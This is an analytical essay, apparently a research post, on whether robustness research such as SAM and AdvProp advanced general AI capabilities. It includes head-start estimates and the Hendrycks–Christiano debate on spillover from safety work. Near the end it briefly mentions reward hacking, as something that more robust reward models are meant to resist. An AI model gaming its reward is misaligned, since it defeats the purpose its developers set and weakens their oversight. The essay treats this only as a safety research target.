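Developers will evidently accept a new optimizer, and the engineering work it requires, if it performs better in comparisons, so reluctance to change optimizers does not explain SAM's absence. Moonshot adopted Muon after its own experiments showed that it substantially outperformed AdamW with the same model size, data and computation. DeepSeek later adopted Muon too, citing faster convergence and better stability. In language pretraining, SAM has so far lost comparisons like Moonshot's.

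Cheaper substitutes are often available as well. When good text runs short, a developer can vary the text instead of regularizing the model. Moonshot tested this with an early version of Kimi K2 on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge:

| Training text | Passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 | 28.9% |

Rephrasing training text works like data augmentation for images and doesn't require an adversary. Writing the new versions takes computation, but developers can reuse them to train later models.

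Models trained with SAM also withstood quantization better, but quantization-aware training is a substitute for this benefit. DeepSeek used it in post-training. The method keeps a precise copy of the weights, rounds them to 4 bits before each calculation and applies the resulting gradient to the precise copy. The model therefore learns with the same rounding it will have in use, whereas SAM prepares it for a harmful shift in the direction of the gradient. Outside research notes on *Kimi K3* list quantization-aware training in Moonshot's recipe too. This is robustness training in the broad sense, since it prepares a model for disturbed weights, but its purpose is to save memory and computation.

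Fine-tuning is harder to prepare for in this way, because a developer does not know in advance how later training will change the weights. Reduced forgetting may therefore be the most likely reason for language model developers to adopt SAM. Using SAM only near the end of pretraining adds little compute. Watts and colleagues also found that its benefits added to those of an existing method that protects important weights during fine-tuning.

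Developers may get part of SAM's benefit without using it by keeping the learning rate high until shortly before the end of pretraining. DeepSeek held V4's learning rate at its peak for most of training and lowered it to a tenth of that value near the end. DeepSeek does not mention forgetting when it describes the schedule, so any benefit may be accidental.

Developers may also overlook this benefit because they usually choose a pretraining recipe by the model's loss or benchmark scores before fine-tuning or quantization.

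## Would the gains have come anyway?

A technique can improve models but have little effect on AI progress if someone else was about to find it or something equally good. SAM and AdvProp are the best test cases, because both improved image classifiers and their papers show where the ideas came from. How soon other people would have had the same ideas is a matter of judgement, and AI safety researchers disagree about it. Some of them think their field should avoid work that could speed up AI in general.

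### Gain multiplied by head start

Let *A*(*t*) be the performance of the best models at time *t*, and *A*₀(*t*) the performance they would have had if robustness research had never produced the technique. Its contribution is the difference, added up over time:

$$C = \int \big(A(t)-A_0(t)\big)\,dt$$

If the technique adds a fixed gain *G* that would otherwise have arrived *T* years later, the benefit of having it earlier is *G* × *T*.

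Suppose a training method adds 1 percentage point of accuracy in 2020 and every leading developer adopts it at once. Without it, another group would have published an equivalent method in 2022. The contribution is then 2 point-years, but it changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Gain | Head start | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 points | 2 years | 2.0 point-years |
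| A rival publishes after six months | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A cheaper method already provides 0.7 points | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Both of these | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| No rival for ten years, but developers abandon this kind of model after three | 1.0 | 3 | 3.0 |

Nobody knows the head start exactly, and a long delay can account for most of the expected head start even if it was unlikely. With a 60% chance that a rival appears after six months and a 40% chance that it takes five years, the expected head start is 0.3 + 2.0 = 2.3 years. Someone who thinks quick rediscovery was likely can therefore still credit the technique with a large contribution.

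People who worry about dangerous AI often care more about when AI will reach certain milestones than about point-years. If the efficiency of training doubles every year, a method that makes training 2% more efficient is equivalent to log₂(1.02) years of progress, or about ten days. But it brings a future milestone ten days closer only if nobody else would have found the method before then. Otherwise it affects the date only indirectly, for example by attracting investment.

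### The ancestry of SAM

SAM came mainly from research on generalization. Foret and colleagues trace the search for flat minima to a 1995 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and describe the pair's 1997 paper as perhaps the first to penalize sharpness. Later researchers tried smoothing the loss landscape, favouring broad valleys and averaging weights from different points in training. According to Foret and colleagues, earlier measures of sharpness were hard to compute and differentiate, a problem SAM avoids.

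Some of SAM's developers had worked on these problems before. Hossein Mobahi wrote a 2016 paper on smoothing the loss landscape. Mobahi and Behnam Neyshabur also co-wrote the 2019 comparison of 40 generalization measures, which the SAM paper cites as a reason to penalize sharpness.

SAM's shift along the gradient closely resembles the fast gradient sign method, but Foret and colleagues derive it from a standard result about norms. They cite neither the 2014 paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method nor Mądry and colleagues' paper on min-max training. Adversarial training may still have influenced them, since it was one of the best-known ideas in machine learning by 2020.

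Several groups had similar ideas at about the same time. Foret and colleagues say the work closest to theirs is a concurrent 2020 study by Sun and co-authors, who corrupted a network's parameters to expose its vulnerabilities. They add that SAM has "a different basis", a theory of generalization. Two other methods also date from 2020: adversarial weight perturbation, which makes networks more resistant to attacks on their inputs, and adversarial model perturbation, which, like SAM, is meant to improve ordinary accuracy. Foret and colleagues mention neither method in their discussion of related work.

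Many similar methods appeared at about the same time, so SAM itself probably had a head start of months. If that was six months, its largest equal-budget gain on ImageNet, 1.8 points for ResNet-152, comes to 0.9 point-years.

However, this clustering shows only that the SAM paper was replaceable, not that robustness research as a whole was. All of these groups worked in a field that already knew about adversarial training. If adversarial training gave each of them the idea, SAM might have arrived much later without robustness research.

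SAM would probably have arrived without robustness research, but perhaps a few years later. Its derivation starts from flat minima and a generalization bound and needs only a simple approximation to reach the algorithm. None of these steps depends on adversarial examples. But researchers had studied flat minima for 25 years before anyone turned them into a practical method that worked this well, so having the necessary ideas does not guarantee quick progress.

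### The ancestry of AdvProp

AdvProp depends on robustness research much more directly. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* takes its attack from Mądry and colleagues and credits the idea of training on both clean and attacked pictures to earlier papers on adversarial training. Its main addition was the second set of batch normalization layers. But the paper presents AdvProp as a type of data augmentation, with the goal of improving accuracy on clean pictures instead of defending against attacks.

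The choice of attack made little difference to AdvProp's accuracy. EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.2% with both PGD and an older version that does not start from random noise. When Xie and colleagues removed the limit on perturbation size, accuracy was 85.3%. The older attack was available by 2016 and batch normalization by 2015, so someone could have built AdvProp about three years earlier. Nobody did, which suggests that the idea was not obvious.

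Another possible reason for the delay is that AdvProp helped large networks most, and EfficientNet-B7 appeared only in 2019, the same year as AdvProp. Plain adversarial training with a weak attack gave B7 nearly all the same gain, and a robustness researcher might well have tried it within a year or so.

The extra layers also helped with non-adversarial images. Xie and colleagues added a third set to keep separate statistics for images altered by AutoAugment. This raised the accuracy of the small EfficientNet-B0 from 77.6% to 77.9%, though B7 stayed at 85.2%. A researcher working only on augmentation could therefore have had a reason to invent separate layers.

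Without any robustness research, developers would have had no gradient-based attacks to borrow and probably no AdvProp, but they would still have had other ways to reach similar accuracy. Masked autoencoding later surpassed AdvProp's record without adversarial images, which limits how long AdvProp's head start could have mattered. If the head start was one year, B7's 0.7-point gain amounts to 0.7 point-years, or less if better augmentation would have supplied part of the gain.

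### Motive, method and funding

Whether AdvProp and SAM count as products of robustness research depends on whether one judges them by their methods, motives or funding. Each criterion matters for a different question.

What would have been missing without robustness research depends on the method. AdvProp could not have existed in its actual form, but SAM probably could have.

A rule that safety researchers should avoid improving capabilities would not have stopped AdvProp or SAM, because both teams were openly trying to make models more accurate. To prevent AdvProp, the rule would have had to stop earlier researchers from publishing their attacks, even though those attacks had mostly lowered ImageNet accuracy at the time.

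Neither the AdvProp paper nor the SAM paper acknowledges money from an AI safety organisation. Cihang Xie worked on AdvProp as an intern at Google, and a grant from the US Office of Naval Research partly supported Xie and Alan Yuille. SAM came from researchers at Google and its parent company Alphabet, and Pierre Foret worked on it as part of the Google AI Residency. If a safety funder had refused to pay for either project, nothing would have changed, though cutting support for the underlying research on attacks might have made a difference.

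### The exchange between Hendrycks and Christiano

In a January 2023 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that work on capabilities and work on alignment are "almost the same thing" and that progress on each had helped the other. A forum post, *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety* (2023), led to an exchange in the comments between Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on AugMix and PixMix.

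Christiano disagreed with Altman's claim that making AI more capable also makes it safer. Christiano cared about how safe a system is at a given level of capability, and thought reaching that level faster does not help. But Christiano agreed that a lot of safety work makes AI more useful, with robustness and RLHF as the main examples, and thought that avoiding all such work would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

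Hendrycks replied that many areas of safety research do not have this problem. Most work on adversarial robustness has no "general capabilities externalities", and neither does work on detecting anomalies or hidden malicious behaviour in models. Hendrycks wanted researchers to make avoiding such externalities an explicit goal and to measure whether they had succeeded.

Hendrycks's argument rests partly on doubts about researchers' judgment. Hendrycks accepted that the underlying aim is a better balance between safety and capabilities, which could in principle justify some capability gains. But researchers are uncertain about the effects of their work and have strong incentives to build more powerful models. If they judge projects case by case, they may talk themselves into ones that mainly speed up AI. Hendrycks therefore thought a stricter rule would work better in practice.

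Christiano had two main objections. Companies cannot use AI for many purposes because it is too unreliable, so any work that makes real systems more robust also makes them more valuable. And a rule that focuses on the ratio of safety to capabilities can favour the wrong projects. Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety and no capability, while another takes the same effort and produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. The first has the better ratio, but Christiano would prefer the second. Christiano's own measure is roughly

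$$\text{value} = S - X K$$

where *S* is the progress on safety, *K* is how much the project speeds up AI and *X* is how bad one thinks that is. The first project scores 1 and the second 10 − *X*, so the second is better as long as *X* is less than 9.

Hendrycks could accept this formula and still defend the rule, because nobody can measure *K* or *X* very well, and a researcher who wants to do the second project has a reason to underestimate both.

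### What counts as a capability

Hendrycks and Christiano partly disagree because they mean different things by capability. Christiano's first objection is about products becoming more valuable. Hendrycks means general abilities that help with almost any task, such as classification, reasoning, planning and following instructions, and does not count every commercial improvement. His main measure in vision is ImageNet accuracy, because it predicts performance on many other tasks.

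By this definition, a classifier that performs better on foggy pictures but no better on clear ones has not gained general capability. A self-driving car company would still pay for it, and the extra revenue could fund further AI development. Hendrycks acknowledges this effect but considers it very small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly.

Hendrycks's definition also includes efficiency and helpfulness. Pretraining with SAM could count as improving capability, because models that withstand quantization better are cheaper to run at a given quality. More robust reward models could count too, if they make assistants more helpful.

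Others go further and argue that robustness is itself a general capability. An AI agent that fails whenever a website changes is a poor agent, just as a person who can read only perfectly printed text is a poor reader. On this view, robustness research is capabilities research, and gains in standard performance are a direct result of it rather than a side effect.

This is convincing for ordinary disturbances, such as snow, typing mistakes and software tools that fail, because systems encounter these even when nobody is attacking them. It is less convincing for worst-case attacks. Imagine that inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1 and that a model gets 1% of the line wrong:

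| Where the mistakes are | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy when an attacker can move each input by 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| One block in the middle | 99% | 98% |
| 100 tiny blocks, spread evenly | 99% | 0% |

In the second case, every correct point is less than 0.005 from a mistake, so the attacker always succeeds. The two models are equally accurate when no one is attacking, so making the second as robust as the first would greatly improve security without changing ordinary accuracy.

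Hendrycks and colleagues argue in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that companies have reasons to make systems partly robust but tend not to prepare for extreme events outside their experience. If so, companies would mostly have done the robustness work that makes products more valuable anyway. Safety researchers contribute more by working on rare and extreme cases, where the commercial benefit is usually smaller.

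### Is AdvProp a counterexample?

Hendrycks wrote in the exchange that an improvement in adversarial robustness "harms ImageNet accuracy". This seems to contradict AdvProp, which had used adversarial examples to set an ImageNet record three years earlier.

Hendrycks was describing models that become more resistant to attack, and these usually do lose clean accuracy. The AdvProp paper measures robustness on corrupted, stylized and naturally difficult images, but not under attack. It therefore gives no evidence that the network gained both adversarial robustness and accuracy, and isn't strictly a counterexample to Hendrycks's claim.

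AdvProp does contradict the broader claim that methods from adversarial robustness research cannot raise general capability. Hendrycks did not quite make that claim, because he wrote "most" rather than "all". But the broader claim matters more for spillover, because others can use a published attack for any purpose. Measuring a robustness paper's externalities would require looking at what others later built with its methods as well as the accuracy of its own models.

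Hendrycks also said that if adversarial robustness research became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, many capabilities researchers would start working on it, and safety researchers should move to something else. This partly happened around 2020, when Google released networks trained with AdvProp, but the interest did not last once other methods gave better results.

For text, Hendrycks's assessment fits the evidence less well. The fifth post in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, says that automated and virtual adversarial attacks do not improve language models' general capabilities much, but that adversarial examples written by people seem to. The experiments described earlier suggest nearly the opposite, since SMART's virtual adversarial training raised scores on ordinary tasks more than the human-written examples in Adversarial NLI did. Both effects look small for today's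 models, so the overall conclusion may still be right. But researchers' impressions of which work has externalities are evidently not very reliable.

### How replaceable was the work?

Christiano estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, the spillover from their work would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Christiano reasoned that 10% more people in capabilities research might speed up progress by about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and much of the progress comes from computing power, and that safety researchers would add less because they are not trying to speed up progress.

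A limit of 1% assumes that safety researchers accidentally contribute to capabilities at most a third as much as people who are trying to. This seems high for robustness research, because few of its methods improved leading systems. A 1% speed-up over ten years would save about five weeks.

Christiano called this a rough argument that the facts of a particular case could overturn. Its main weakness is that it concerns an average, while a few discoveries may account for most of the effect of research. He also thinks that when people concerned about safety sped up AI, they mostly did it on purpose, especially by training GPT-3 at OpenAI, which would not be spillover.

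More detailed estimates exist for RLHF, which affected products much more than AdvProp or SAM did. Christiano (2023) argues in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that RLHF became more important over time, but that somebody was also increasingly certain to develop it. Simpler methods, such as training models to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. In a footnote added much later, Christiano guesses that RLHF work and other early language model training at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, which might have brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

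Critics pointed to ChatGPT as a reason to think the effect was much larger. One commenter compared its release to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. In a reply under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano puts that sum at 2–5% of total investment and guesses that such an increase could bring advanced AI one or two weeks closer. He thinks not releasing ChatGPT might have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

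These are guesses, and they depend a lot on how quickly others would have acted. In another comment under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano argues that the team behind ChatGPT would obviously have used RLHF or something equally good, and that if nobody had adopted RLHF, it would most likely have been because simpler alternatives worked just as well. But according to the transcript of Altman's interview, outside developers had access to the underlying model for about ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Altman had expected one of them to build a similar chatbot, but nobody quite did. Ideas that seem obvious afterwards can go unused for a while, as AdvProp's ingredients did.

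The AI safety company Conjecture rejects the claim that advancing capabilities matters little if others would soon do the same work. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, it calls this a "dangerous argument". It argues that the harm is much greater than it may appear, and that a merely plausible argument is not enough to justify advancing capabilities.

This caution is justified because the head start calculated for one group can be close to zero even when the groups together have a large effect. For example, if ten groups each reason that the other nine will make a discovery anyway, all ten may pursue it, and it will arrive sooner than if they had all held back. This matters less for robustness research if, as with AdvProp and SAM, the competing groups are mostly accuracy researchers who would not hold back.

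### Should safety researchers avoid spillover?

A month after the exchange, Hendrycks defended the rule again in a talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions* (2023). He pointed out that a team can train a model on ten times as much data, see its safety test score rise, and publish this as safety progress. To rule that out, a paper should report a measure of general capability alongside the safety measure and show that safety improved by more than the usual trend would predict. "Safetywashing" later applied a similar test to whole benchmarks.

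This advice is useful and easy to follow, even for people who do not want to avoid spillover. If Hendrycks is right that most robustness work has no externalities, the stricter rule would rarely stop a robustness project. It would stop more projects in areas where safety and usefulness are hard to separate.

Reward models are the clearest example. In the talk, Hendrycks recommended making them more robust to reward hacking. In his post, Christiano also supports improving robustness through adversarial training, and acknowledges that such work will keep making AI more useful, so both favour research like Adv-RM. But Adv-RM also made the trained model slightly better, so it might fail a strict reading of Hendrycks's rule. It would be acceptable under Christiano's formula unless even a small increase in capability is very harmful.

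Christiano also argues that holding back useful work can lead to a more sudden jump later. If researchers leave easy improvements unused, people will underestimate what AI can do, and progress will be faster once someone uses them. Conjecture rejects this argument too. The argument is weak for AdvProp and SAM, because leaving gains of a point or so in image classification unused would not have made people underestimate AI by much.

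The forum post *Project Proposal* noted that, as far as its author knew, nobody had evaluated such trade-offs thoroughly and systematically. It suggested that one to four people might spend up to two years on the question and produce practical guidelines for safety researchers. It also warned that current attitudes could come from motivated reasoning, since researchers want to continue their work and see nobody around them worrying. The same bias could lead them to overestimate how likely it is that someone else would have done the work anyway.
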